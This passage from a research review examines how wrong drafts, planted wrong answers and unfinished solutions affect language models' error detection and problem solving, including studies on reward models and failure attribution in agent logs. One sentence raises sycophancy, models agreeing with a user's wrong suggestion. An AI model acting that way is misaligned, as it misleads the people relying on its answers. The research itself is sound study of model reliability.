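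The strongest models lost much less. GPT-5 scored 88.8% on AIME 2024 without a draft and 88.1% with a wrong one. It lost about six points on both AIME 2025 and another competition, HMMT 2025, but gained a point on HMMT 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the same score with and without a wrong draft on two of the four competitions and lost three to four points on the others. With only 10 to 21 problems in each set, differences of this size are weak evidence about any one competition. Together, they suggest that wrong drafts were a much smaller problem for the best models of 2025 than for small open ones.

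The next table gives scores on the AIME 2024 problems for the six open models on which Cheng and colleagues ran further tests.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check it | Wrong draft, not told to check it | Wrong draft, labelled incorrect | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 63.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 17.5 | 53.1 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 76.9 | 84.4 |
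| Nemotron-7B | 67.5 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 43.8 | 48.8 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 30.6 | 31.9 | 41.9 | 66.3 |

GPT-OSS-20B's fall from 51.9% to 17.5% was partly due to the prompt's instruction to check the draft first. Without that instruction, it scored 41.3%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. The larger GPT-OSS model also recovered much of its loss, but the Nemotron and Qwen3 models changed little, though on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 23% without the instruction and 34% with it. Both Qwen3 models lost more than 20 points with or without the instruction, which is better evidence of how much harm wrong text does by itself than GPT-OSS-20B's fall.

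### Do models copy the structure of the draft?

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test whether a wrong draft shapes a model's new solution or only distracts the model by making the prompt longer. In this game, the player combines four whole numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. The difference between two answers is the tree edit distance, which is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one point.

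Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a wrong draft proposes (1 + 2 + 4) × 3, which is 21. Swapping the 3 and the 4 gives a correct answer, (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 = 24, which is two relabellings away. Another correct answer, (1 + 3) × (2 + 4), has a differently shaped tree and takes more changes to reach.

The researchers had each model answer with and without reading a wrong draft, then measured how far each answer was from the draft. Answers written after reading it were consistently closer. This could have been because the original prompt allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but the resemblance remained when the researchers removed that permission.

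The swap above shows that resemblance is not harmful in itself, but here it accompanied lower scores. GPT-OSS-20B solved 78% of the puzzles alone and 42% with a wrong draft. The test cannot show which part of the draft influenced the model, because in the Game of 24 the proposed expression is both the working and the answer. A draft stopped at its error might have had the same effect.

### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

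A wrong draft can mislead models even when they are told its answer is wrong, so failing to notice the error can't be the only cause. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to warn the model repeatedly, in capital letters, that the draft's final answer was incorrect and must not be copied. With the warning, the Nemotron and Qwen3 models did better on the AIME 2024 problems than without it, but still worse than with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B gained nothing, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 43.8% to 25.0%.

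The exception was MMLU-Redux, where five of the six models scored higher with a draft labelled wrong than with no draft. This may be because the label rules out one of the multiple-choice options, although the models made no such gain on GPQA, which is also multiple-choice.

In the runs where GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it scored 28.5% on the AIME 2024 problems, still far below the 51.9% it achieved alone. Nemotron-32B scored 93.3% in the equivalent runs, above its usual 83.8%. A model that judged the draft correctly was probably doing well in that run anyway, so Nemotron's gain may not be real. The same selection probably raised GPT-OSS-20B's score too, which makes its poor result more striking.

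Some models, then, are still influenced by a wrong solution after they detect the error. The 2024 experiment found its largest gains in detection, but even if cutting off the later steps helps a model notice the error, the remaining text may still make it harder to reach the right answer.

### Filtering the draft or starting afresh

Cheng and colleagues also tried to clean up the draft before the model used it. In the more reliable of their two methods, the model first wrote a general plan without seeing the draft. It then picked out the draft's steps that were correct and useful under that plan, and solved the problem seeing only those steps. On AIME 2024, each of the six models then scored either higher than it did without a draft or at most three points lower (last column of the table).

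Filtering was less successful in other tests. GPT-OSS-20B scored 46% on the HMMT 2025 problems with filtered drafts and 59% with no draft. Qwen3-32B scored 39% on MMLU-Redux with filtered drafts and 71% with no draft. Filtering relies on the model to judge which steps are sound, and it at least doubles the computation. The other method, in which the model rewrote the whole draft before solving the problem, gave more uneven results. The researchers think this is because the wrong draft also influenced the rewriting.

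The filtered draft is the study's condition closest to a stopped solution. A stopped solution ends with the error, while a successful filter removes the error and everything that depends on it, and may keep sound steps that come later. The success on AIME 2024 therefore shows that removing wrong text helped, but it doesn't show whether removing only the steps after the error would have helped.

A second remedy was to train the model to start afresh. The researchers built 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. For the wrong drafts, the examples used GPT-OSS-20B's own reasoning, in which it first concluded that the draft was incorrect and then solved the problem as if the draft were not there. From the correct drafts, the model learned to reuse the answer. After this training, its score with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but by only two to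 seven points on the other three competitions.

After the training, the model did much worse when given a correct draft. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 73% to 51%, and it lost more than 20 points on each of the other competitions. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between resisting wrong context and using good context. It suggests that wrong drafts do harm for the same reason that correct drafts help, which is that the model relies on what it reads.

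### A wrong answer with no working

The best evidence for anchoring comes from wrong answers presented without any reasoning. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into prompts in two ways. Either the user suggested the answer ("I think the correct answer is ..."), or the conversation showed the model giving it in one or more earlier replies. In the mathematics and multiple-choice tasks, the wrong answer had no reasoning to support it. The researchers call the result "pigeonholing" because the context confines a model to a narrow set of answers.

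GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 43 problems about the arrangement of geometric shapes, with wrong answers planted in the conversation. The planted answer was usually the wrong answer that the model itself gave most often, or a random number if the model always answered correctly. A wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy by an average of 39%, and wrong answers in the model's earlier replies reduced it by 37%.

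The planted answer may have lowered accuracy only by disturbing the models, without leading them to choose it. To check whether the models followed it, Nam and colleagues examined which wrong options seven smaller models chose on GPQA. Each question has four options, three of them wrong, and the researchers planted one of the wrong ones at random. If the planted answer had no influence, about a third of the models' wrong choices would match it. The table gives the actual share.

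| Model | Suggested once by the user | In 2 earlier replies | In 5 earlier replies | In 10 earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35% | 45% | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89% | 58% | 65% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 66% | 80% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 64% | 72% | 77% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47% | 87% | 90% | 94% |

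Nam and colleagues summarise these shares as above 75%, but that is true of every model only after ten wrong replies. After a single suggestion from the user, Gemma 2 2B's share was barely above chance. Still, every share in the table exceeds a third, and each model's share rose as the wrong answer appeared in more replies.

The models' answers also became less varied. The researchers asked each model the same question 50 times and measured how widely its choices were spread. After ten earlier replies with the same answer, Gemma 2 9B chose a single option all 50 times on every question. Variety also fell when the planted answer was correct, so the models favored the planted answer whether or not it was right.

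If a bare wrong answer can mislead the model that reads it, the wrong final answer of a completed solution might too. This is the strongest argument for stopping, because a solution cut at its first error normally has no final answer. It also explains how a single short line at the end could matter more than several steps of working.

The argument still has gaps. A user's suggestion may influence models partly through sycophancy, their tendency to agree with the user, but a teacher who asks a model to mark a student's work is not endorsing the student's answer. In the other condition, the wrong answer appeared in the model's own earlier replies, often several times, while a completed solution typically states its answer once. The models also had to answer a question rather than judge a solution. Anchoring would explain the 2024 results only if wrong text that influences a model's own answer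 also makes the model more willing to accept someone else's.

### Separating the error from what follows it

The size of these effects does not establish how much stopping would help. Suppose a model reaches the right answer with probability a when it works alone, s when it has read a stopped solution, and c when it has read the completed version of the same solution. The total harm done by the completed solution is then the sum of two parts:

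a − c = (a − s) + (s − c).

The term a − s is the harm done by the text up to and including the error, and s − c is the harm done by everything after it. The case for stopping requires s − c to be positive. Cheng and colleagues measured only the total, a − c, which was 34 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024. That harm could come entirely from the text up to and including the error, or entirely from the later steps. The value of s − c could even be negative, if the later steps helped the model and the earlier text did more than 34 points of harm.

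None of the further tests in *Contextual Drag* cut a draft off at its first error, so they do not show whether stopping there would mislead the model less. They varied the draft's position in the prompt, the number of drafts, the mix of correct and wrong ones, and the instruction to check them. Two other studies also leave this open. Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in a conversation, and Nam and colleagues planted bare answers, which had no later steps to remove.

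Li and colleagues measured all three quantities, but on much older models. For GPT-3.5, which corrected few flawed solutions in either form, nearly all of the loss was in a − s. The form of the task caused part of that loss, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about attributing the harm of a wrong solution mainly to its later steps.

A direct test would give a model the same flawed solution in three forms: cut off at the first error, cut off there but followed by the original final answer, and complete. If anchoring is the main cause, adding the answer should account for most of the drop in how often the model finds and fixes the error. If support or imitation is the main cause, most of the drop should come from the steps between the error and the answer.

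Research on wrong context mostly measures whether a model reaches the right answer, which corresponds to correction. It provides much less evidence about detection, where stopping helped most. Cheng and colleagues asked models to judge every draft, but they reported how well the models solved the problems, not how often they identified wrong drafts.

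## The case for finishing: later steps reveal earlier errors

The steps after an error can also help reveal it. If valid steps lead from a line to a contradiction, an impossible quantity or an answer that fails a check, that line or something before it must be wrong. A judging model that reads only the stopped solution doesn't see this evidence. Research on scoring models and failed agent runs partly supports this view. Later text seems to help most when the judging model can compare it with something outside the solution, such as the known answer or a user's complaint.

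### An impossible number of people

Suppose a model has to work out how many people are left on a bus that starts with 40, after a quarter of them get off at the first stop and 25 get off at the second. In the correct solution, 10 people get off first, leaving 30, and then 25 get off, leaving 5. A flawed solution begins "40 / 4 = 10, so 10 people are left after the first stop". The division is right, and the number 10 appears in the correct solution too, so a judging model that mainly checks arithmetic could easily accept the line. The next step is "10 − 25 = −15 people are left", which a reader can reject without recalculating anything because the number of people can't be negative.

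A reader who worked out every consequence of every line would gain nothing from the second step, because it follows from the first step and the problem. Other readers benefit because the completed solution shows them some of the consequences they would otherwise have to work out themselves to check the earlier steps.

Whether the check works depends on the numbers. If only 7 people had got off at the second stop, the same mistake would have led to 10 − 7 = 3, which is wrong but possible. Natalia's 60 clips are equally plausible. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 insert one error and calculate correctly from there, which may have produced many errors with plausible results like these, leaving later steps little chance to reveal them.

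Even a result of −15 doesn't show where the error is. A judging model could blame the subtraction in step 2, so an absurd result helps more directly with detecting an error than with locating it.

### Scoring each step from both directions

A process reward model is a model trained to score each step of a solution for correctness. Most of them read from left to right, so the score for a step cannot depend on anything after it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, added a second reading in which the steps appear in reverse order. For a problem q and a solution with steps s₁ to s_T, the forward and backward scores of step t are

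F(t) = f(s_t | q, s₁, …, s_{t−1})

B(t) = f(s_t | q, s_T, …, s_{t+1}).

The backward score uses the steps after step t but none of the steps before it. A small network called a gate then looks at the model's internal states from both readings and chooses a weight g(t) between 0 and 1. The combined score is

R(t) = g(t) × F(t) + (1 − g(t)) × B(t).

If a step's forward score is 0.9, its backward score is 0.2 and the gate is 0.25, its combined score is 0.375. The solution's score is the lowest of its steps' combined scores.

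In one example, a sequence starts at 1 and each new term is twice the last one plus 1. The terms are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, given by the formula 2ⁿ − 1. A flawed solution lists the terms correctly, conjectures the formula 2n − 1, and then tries to prove it with a false induction step. A forward-only model gave the conjecture a score of 1.00 and every later step at least 0.99. A backward-only model gave the conjecture 0.29, the false induction step 0.00 and the conclusion 0.08.

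The backward-only model read the conclusion first, with only the problem to compare it to, so some of its success probably came from checking the final answer rather than following the consequences of the error. A careful forward reader could also have rejected the conjecture at once, since 2n − 1 gives 5 for the third term and the solution had just listed 7.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested the method on three base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. When the scoring model picked the best of 8 to 128 candidate solutions, adding the backward reading raised accuracy in all 54 set-ups, by a relative 10.6% on average. They also used ProcessBench, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions whose first error the model locates and the share of sound solutions it accepts. F1 rose in all 12 comparisons, by a relative 37.7% on average. That percentage is large partly because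 some starting scores were very low. The average F1 rose from 24.6 to 30.2 out of 100, and the three comparisons on olympiad problems account for about two-thirds of the relative gain.

Reading a solution twice doubles the computation, which alone could have explained the improvement, so the researchers also averaged the scores of two separately trained forward models. In one set-up, a single forward model picked a correct solution for 41.4% of competition problems, two forward models for 43.6%, and the bidirectional model for 48.5%. The bidirectional model beat two forward models in every set-up they tested, though in another the difference was less than half a percentage point.

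The backward-only model was more accurate than the forward-only model early in a solution and less accurate near the end, so each did best where it had already read most of the text. The gate learned to rely more on the backward score for early steps and more on the forward score for late ones. This supports finishing the solution when the error is early, which is where finishing should matter most, because an early error has the most text after it. However, the researchers measured accuracy against labels from the Math-Shepherd dataset, which record whether a model could reach the right answer from a step, not whether a person judged the step correct.

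### Judging a prefix by its continuations

The method behind those labels uses later steps in another way. It ignores the steps that originally followed and has a solving model, called a completer, write several new continuations of the prefix. Software then compares their final answers with the known right answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to that answer. With N continuations from step t, they estimated it in two ways:

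soft score = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / N

hard score = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a completer writes eight continuations from each of three starting points in the bus problem, with these results:

| Starting point | Right answers | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
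| "10 people get off, so 30 are left" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| "10 people are left" | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

The soft score separates the sound step from the flawed one, but the hard score labels both correct because one completion from the flawed step succeeded. In that completion, the completer might have reached −15, an impossible number, and gone back to correct the error. If so, the same number that would help a judging model detect the error helped the completer repair it.

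Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions using eight continuations per step, and checked the method by labelling 160 steps by hand. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, 86% of the hard labels were right. The hard labels became less accurate when they sampled more continuations, which they attributed to false positives, since each extra continuation is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step. The soft scores, however, moved closer to the human labels with more continuations.

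The method takes a lot of sampling, since a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations at eight per step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the sampling with a binary search. The completer starts from the middle step. If any continuation succeeds, the search moves to the second half of the solution, and if none does, it moves to the first half. A 16-step solution then takes about four rounds of sampling instead of 16.

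### When the completer repairs the error

A completer can place the first error too early or too late. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from four completers with the human labels in ProcessBench. A weak completer may fail even from a correct prefix, which produces an early label. A stronger one is less likely to fail this way but more likely to repair a real error and succeed anyway, which produces a late label or none. On problems that the completers usually solved, late labels were more common than early ones, though most were close to the true position.

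*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the same false positives and corrects for them by dividing the success rate after a step by the success rate from the problem alone. For the flawed step in the bus problem, that gives 0.125 / 0.75, or about 0.17. Ding and colleagues use a similar ratio, capped at 1, and soften the labels of steps just before the apparent error. Training on the adjusted labels raised a scoring model's F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1.

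Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that the problem is more basic than noise. Continuations estimate future success, whereas an error label is about whether the present step is correct. They trained scoring models on labels from three sources and tested them on ProcessBench, with these F1 scores:

| Source of the labels | Training solutions | GSM8K (easiest) | Omni-MATH (hardest) | Average of four sets |
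|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A judging model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Continuations gave the best labels for easy problems and by far the worst for hard ones. The order reversed when the scoring models had to choose the best of eight solutions, with continuations first at 65.9% and human labels last at 64.9%. The gap is tiny, but the reversal makes sense because a prediction of success is more useful for choosing an answer than for finding a mistake. Training on only the solutions where the continuations and the judging model agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the data, gave results comparable to training on all of the judging model's labels.

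In some of its training data, the same team removed every step after the first one labelled wrong, to avoid confusing the model. This applies the case for stopping to training, but the team did it as a precaution, not because a test had shown it helped.

Sampling continuations provides only indirect evidence for finishing. It shows that possible continuations reveal something about a prefix when the right answer is known. A judging model in Li and colleagues' experiment, however, had no answer key and only one continuation, which was written to carry the error forward.

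### Reading the log of a failed agent run

An agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools such as a web browser, and its log records what it did at each step. When a run fails, developers want to know which step caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs of failed runs in which several agents worked together. Three experts labelled each log with the agent at fault and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction, with the later actions adjusted to match, would have made the run succeed.

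GPT-4o then read the logs in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it flagged a mistake, or by binary search, repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of right answers when GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the task, then the percentage when it was not.

| Reading | Agent, short logs | Exact step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Exact step, long logs |
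|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 54.3 / 51.1 | 12.5 / 13.5 | 55.2 / 53.4 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
| Step by step | 35.2 / 26.0 | 25.5 / 15.3 | 34.5 / 32.8 | 7.0 / 8.8 |
| Binary search | 44.1 / 30.1 | 24.0 / 16.6 | 51.7 / 36.2 | 6.9 / 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |

Reading the whole log was clearly best for naming the agent at fault, while reading step by step was usually better for naming the exact step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues suggest that naming the agent requires a view of how all the agents behaved, and that a long context makes it hard to pick out a single step. The evidence for the effect of long contexts is weaker. There were only 58 long logs, so the gap between 3.5% and 8.8% comes from about three of them. On the short logs, step-by-step reading had a large advantage only when GPT-4o was given the right answer. When it wasn't, every method was worse than guessing for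 naming the exact step.

On the long logs, whole-log reading also came within five steps of the decisive error more often than step-by-step reading did (43% of the time against 34%). In a combined method, the model first named an agent from the whole log, then checked only that agent's steps one at a time. This found the exact step in 12.3% of the long logs, more than either method alone, but used almost nine times as many tokens as whole-log reading.

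Newer models are much better at finding the faulty step from a whole log. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on the same logs without giving them the right answers. Claude Opus 4.6 named the exact step in 47% of the short logs and 28% of the long ones, compared with 14% and 4% for GPT-4o in the earlier test. Step-by-step reading may have improved too, so these results don't settle which way of reading is better. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared both on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Step-by-step reading was the best existing method on the long logs, and whole-log reading was the best on the short logs if answers one step away counted as correct. Whole-log reading also found more of the causes in 50 telecommunications runs, each of which could have several causes.

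### The step that starts a failure and the steps that show it

Some questions about agents can't be answered without seeing later steps, including which mistakes will matter. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every mistake in 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 per run, only one of which was the critical error. The agents later repaired 62% of the other 331 mistakes, while 31% lasted until the end and 7% were never repaired but had no effect. In one harmless mistake, an agent counted four search results as two, but nothing later depended on the count.

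However, finding the critical error is a different task from finding the first error. Later steps don't change whether a step is false or fails to follow, so a solution stopped at its first error contains everything needed to define that error. But a log stopped at the first mistake may not show whether that mistake was critical, because the agent might have been about to repair it.

Agent logs also differ from mathematical solutions in that later steps can add new facts. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent assumes at step 5 that a parameter is 40 instead of inspecting the configuration. It calculates with 40 at step 12 and presents a wrong result at step 20. At step 21 the user points out that the configuration specifies 42. Jiang and colleagues call step 5 the origin of the error, step 12 its propagation and step 20 its manifestation. Someone reading only the first five steps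 could object to the careless assumption but could not know that the number was wrong.

The method starts from the complaint and works backwards, labelling earlier steps with these roles. For logs without a complaint, it adds a message based on the known failure. It found the exact step where the error began in 44% of the short logs, about 12 percentage points more than the best existing method. When answers one step away also counted as correct, accuracy on the short logs rose by an average of 22 points for the older methods and by 12 for the new one. This suggests that the older methods often came close but picked a neighbouring step that inherited or displayed the error.

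In an example from *DeFA* (2026), an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compares two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. The method traces the links between these steps and attributes the error to step 16, matching the human label.

Other methods replace a step and test whether the outcome changes. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose replacement, followed by newly sampled steps, can produce a success. It treats later steps that could also be repaired as consequences. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries up to three replacements for a step and holds the step responsible if any of them leads to success. In three of its four benchmarks, though, a model predicted the new outcome because the run could not be repeated exactly. Like sampled continuations, these tests discard the original later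 steps, so they provide little evidence about whether those steps help a reader.

### When the later steps agree with the error

Later text can also hide an error. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *FALAT* that once an early mistake has corrupted a run, the later steps may be reasonable responses to it, so a reader who checks only whether the log is internally consistent can miss the mistake. They also warn of anchoring, in which a judging model settles on a plausible step and then finds reasons for its choice. A related danger is contextual drag, the harm that wrong drafts do to a model's own solutions.

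The backward scorer has this weakness too. In one problem, the task is to find the radius of a circle whose area divided by its circumference is 20. One solution starts correctly with πr² / (2πr) = 20, but then drops the 2, giving r² / r = 20 and a radius of 20 instead of 40. The backward-only model gave the faulty line a score of 0.63 because the conclusion follows from it. It could not detect the missing 2 because it had not yet processed the previous line. The forward-only model gave the same line 0.01, and the bidirectional model gave it 0.18.

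Common sense rules out −15 people on the bus, but a radius of 20 for the circle looks plausible until the reader substitutes it back into the problem. If later steps only agree with one another, that is no evidence that the first of them is right.

One safeguard, used by Rafi and colleagues, is to have a model write down how the task should be done before it sees any of the intermediate steps. Without this written plan, their method's accuracy at naming the exact step fell from 42.0% to 36.5% on the short logs, but it did not fall on the long ones.

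Qi and colleagues instead look for mistakes at each step with the later steps hidden, then use the later steps to determine which mistakes the agent repaired and which affected the outcome. Across seven sets of logs, their method identified the critical step 34.1% of the time on average, compared with 31.3% for the best model that read each log whole. But on the long logs collected by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 did better by reading each log whole, with 27.6% against the method's 22.4%.

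## The case that unfinished solutions merely look wrong

A model may reject a stopped solution only because it lacks a final answer, but the arguments for stopping and for finishing both assume that the model has detected the error. For example, "48 / 2 = 12" does not give the total number of clips Natalia sold, so a model could reject it without checking the division. If models did this, stopping would have raised the hit rates in the 2024 experiment without helping any model find errors. The published figures rule out the simplest version of this explanation, but a milder version could account for most of the gains for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro.

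### The question put to the judging models

In the detection task, Li and colleagues asked the model whether a solution was correct, and explained that each line was a step and the number after four hash signs was the final answer. They didn't mention that a solution might be unfinished, so a model that found no final answer could reasonably say no. In the correction task, they told the model to expect a single error that would "lead to the final wrong result", but a stopped solution has no final result.

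Li and colleagues do not say whether they also removed the answer line when they cut a solution short. If they kept it, the shortened Natalia solution would jump from "48 / 2 = 12" to 60. If they removed it, the solution would have no final answer. Either way, the text has a visible fault besides the wrong division. Every solution in the comparison was flawed, so a model that answered "incorrect" was always right, whatever its reason.

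### Why the hit rate is not enough

Here is an invented example. Models A and B each judge 100 flawed and 100 sound solutions, all of them unfinished.

| | Flawed solutions rejected | Sound solutions rejected | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 83 | 80 | 51.5% | 0.1 |
| Model B | 55 | 10 | 72.5% | 1.4 |

Model A accepted 20 of the 100 sound solutions, so its balanced accuracy is (83 + 20) / 2. The sensitivity index d′ comes from signal detection theory, which treats a verdict as depending on how wrong a text seems and on how wrong it must seem before the judge rejects it. The index measures only how well the judge separates flawed texts from sound ones:

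d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For model A, d′ is 0.95 − 0.84, or about 0.1. For model B, it is 0.13 + 1.28, or about 1.4. If the judge lowers its threshold for rejection, both rates rise and d′ stays the same, provided that the judge's impressions of flawed and sound texts follow normal curves of equal width.

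A's hit rate is 28 points higher than B's, although A barely distinguishes the two kinds of solution. The example's hit rates are close to GPT-3.5's actual rates on GSM8K, which were 83% for stopped solutions and 55% for completed ones. The false-alarm rates are made up, because Li and colleagues did not test sound solutions that stopped early.

### How many false alarms would explain the gain

They did test sound solutions that were complete, in the side test of prompt wording that they scored by F1. With equal numbers of flawed and sound solutions, a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f, their score works out as

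F1 = 2(1 − f) / (3 − h − f).

GPT-3.5 had a hit rate of 0.547 and, with the prompt that asked for an explanation, an F1 of 0.759. The formula then gives a false-alarm rate of about 11%. The estimate is fairly stable, ranging from 10% to 14% across the nine error types. From the false-alarm rate on completed solutions, we can calculate how high the rate on stopped solutions would have to be for d′ to stay the same. An unchanged d′ would mean that the model had become more likely to reject solutions but no better at distinguishing correct ones from incorrect ones.

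| Model | False alarms on completed solutions, estimated | False alarms on stopped solutions that would leave d′ unchanged | Lowest hit rate on stopped solutions for any error type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 35% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 17% | 69% |
| GLM-4 | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Gemini Pro | 3% | 34% | 38% |

If GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro rejected about a third of sound unfinished solutions, their whole gain in detecting errors on GSM8K would be due to a greater readiness to call any solution wrong. The one-third figure is rough for Gemini Pro. It would be about 20% if the model's false-alarm rate on completed solutions were 1%, and about 43% if that rate were 5%.

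A rise of that size is plausible, because changing only the prompt's wording had a similar effect. When Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was grading a very weak student, its F1 on GSM8K fell from 0.759 to 0.543. If it still caught as many errors, it must have rejected at least 46% of the correct solutions. Both LLaMA-2 models rejected every correct GSM8K solution under that prompt.

The last column of the table limits how much this explanation can account for. If a model rejected a fixed share of unfinished solutions regardless of content, it would reject at least that share for every type of error. Gemini Pro rejected only 38% of the stopped solutions with calculation errors and GLM-4 only 36%, so neither model rejected every solution that lacked an answer. But rejecting 34% of unfinished solutions regardless of content would be enough to explain Gemini Pro's gain, and that is below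 its 38% limit.

The error types offer a further check, because a lower bar should raise z(hit rate) by the same amount for each. For Gemini Pro on GSM8K, it rose by between 1.2 and 1.9 for eight of the nine types, roughly as expected from a lower bar. For context value errors it rose by 3.0, more than sampling error is likely to explain. On MathQA the largest rise was 2.3, for unit conversion errors, and the rise for context value errors was only 1.8. Stopping may therefore have given Gemini Pro some real help with particular types of error, though not the same types on both datasets.

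### Gemini Pro's extra right answers

Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2-13B, which gained most when solutions stopped at the first error, rarely rejected completed solutions. Being readier to reject would help such models most, because they have many errors left to catch. GPT-4 and GLM-4 were already strict. However, LLaMA-2-7B flagged fewer solutions when they stopped at the error, so a missing answer didn't make every model readier to reject.

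Gemini Pro's correction score also rose, but a greater readiness to reject solutions could explain the rise on both GSM8K and MathQA. The prompt allowed a corrected answer only after a rejection, and a model that rejects a solution for the wrong reason can still solve the problem afresh. When GSM8K solutions were stopped at the first error, Gemini Pro flagged about 35 more of every 100 and gave about 24 more right answers. That is 68 extra right answers per 100 extra flags, which is below the 77% of the same problems it solved with no solution to read. On MathQA, it gave 50 extra right answers per 100 extra flags and solved 60% of the problems unaided.

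GPT-3.5 flagged more solutions as wrong when they were unfinished, but this led to almost no additional right answers, even though it could solve most of the problems. If it flagged those solutions because they had no ending, it may have finished them by continuing from the wrong number. In Natalia's case, it would then have "corrected" the answer to 60. Counting how many of its wrong answers matched those of the completed solutions would test this, but Li and colleagues report only whether each answer was right.

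Shorter text is a less likely cause of Gemini Pro's gains. In the length check, which used completed solutions with calculation errors, Gemini Pro caught 4% of the errors in two-step solutions and 20% in nine-step ones. When the error was in the last of eight steps, so that only the answer followed it, it caught 2%, compared with 38% of calculation errors in stopped solutions. The problems differed, but the gap suggests that the final answer mattered more than the length of the text or the steps after the error.

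This fits both anchoring and a tendency to reject solutions that lack an answer. The two explanations predict different results for unfinished solutions whose steps are all correct. A tendency to reject solutions without answers would make a model more likely to reject these too, but removing the influence of a wrong answer would not.

### Telling the model to judge only the steps shown

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation*, dealt with this problem by writing separate prompts for finished and unfinished solutions. They wanted to speed up generation by having a small model draft an answer and a large model check it. If the large model rejects the draft, it judges prefixes of the draft taken at 40-token intervals, keeps the longest acceptable one and continues from there.

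They prompt the large model to answer "Incorrect" for a complete draft if the conclusion is missing or if it has any doubt. For a prefix of a mathematical solution, the model must judge only the steps shown and answer "Correct" unless it can point to a concrete error. Under these rules, "48 / 2 = 24" would fail as a complete solution but pass as a prefix, while "48 / 2 = 12" should fail as both.

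In one example, a custodian has five eight-hour days to clean 80 classrooms at 15 minutes each, and the problem asks what percentage of the day is spent cleaning. The draft correctly finds 20 hours of cleaning, then divides by a single eight-hour day and gets 250%. The large model keeps the steps up to the 20 hours, divides by the full 40 hours instead, and gets 50%.

With Qwen3-235B checking drafts by Qwen3-8B, the system answered 95.2% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 94.8% for the large model alone, and ran 4.3 times as fast. On GPQA, it scored 42.4%, compared with the large model's 46.0%, and ran 1.25 times as fast. Without the prefix checks, it was slower than the large model alone on most benchmarks. The large model must therefore have accepted many unfinished solutions, so a missing answer doesn't necessarily lead to rejection when the instructions allow for it.

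It is unclear how accurate those verdicts were, because Yao and colleagues report error detection only for complete drafts. They also did not try the strict prompt on prefixes. A lenient rule can let errors through. On a question about the world's largest exporter of agricultural goods, the large model kept a prefix saying that the United States was not the largest, then gave the right answer, the United States.

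Yao and colleagues also varied how confident the large model had to be before it could accept a complete draft. When the model chose whichever verdict was more probable, it caught 60% to 70% of the wrong drafts. When it needed 99.7% confidence in "Correct" to accept, it caught nearly all of them. They argue that this did not waste good drafts, but they also report that overall accuracy stayed flat. If so, the model must have wrongly flagged about one more correct draft for each additional wrong one it caught.

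### Changing how strict a model is

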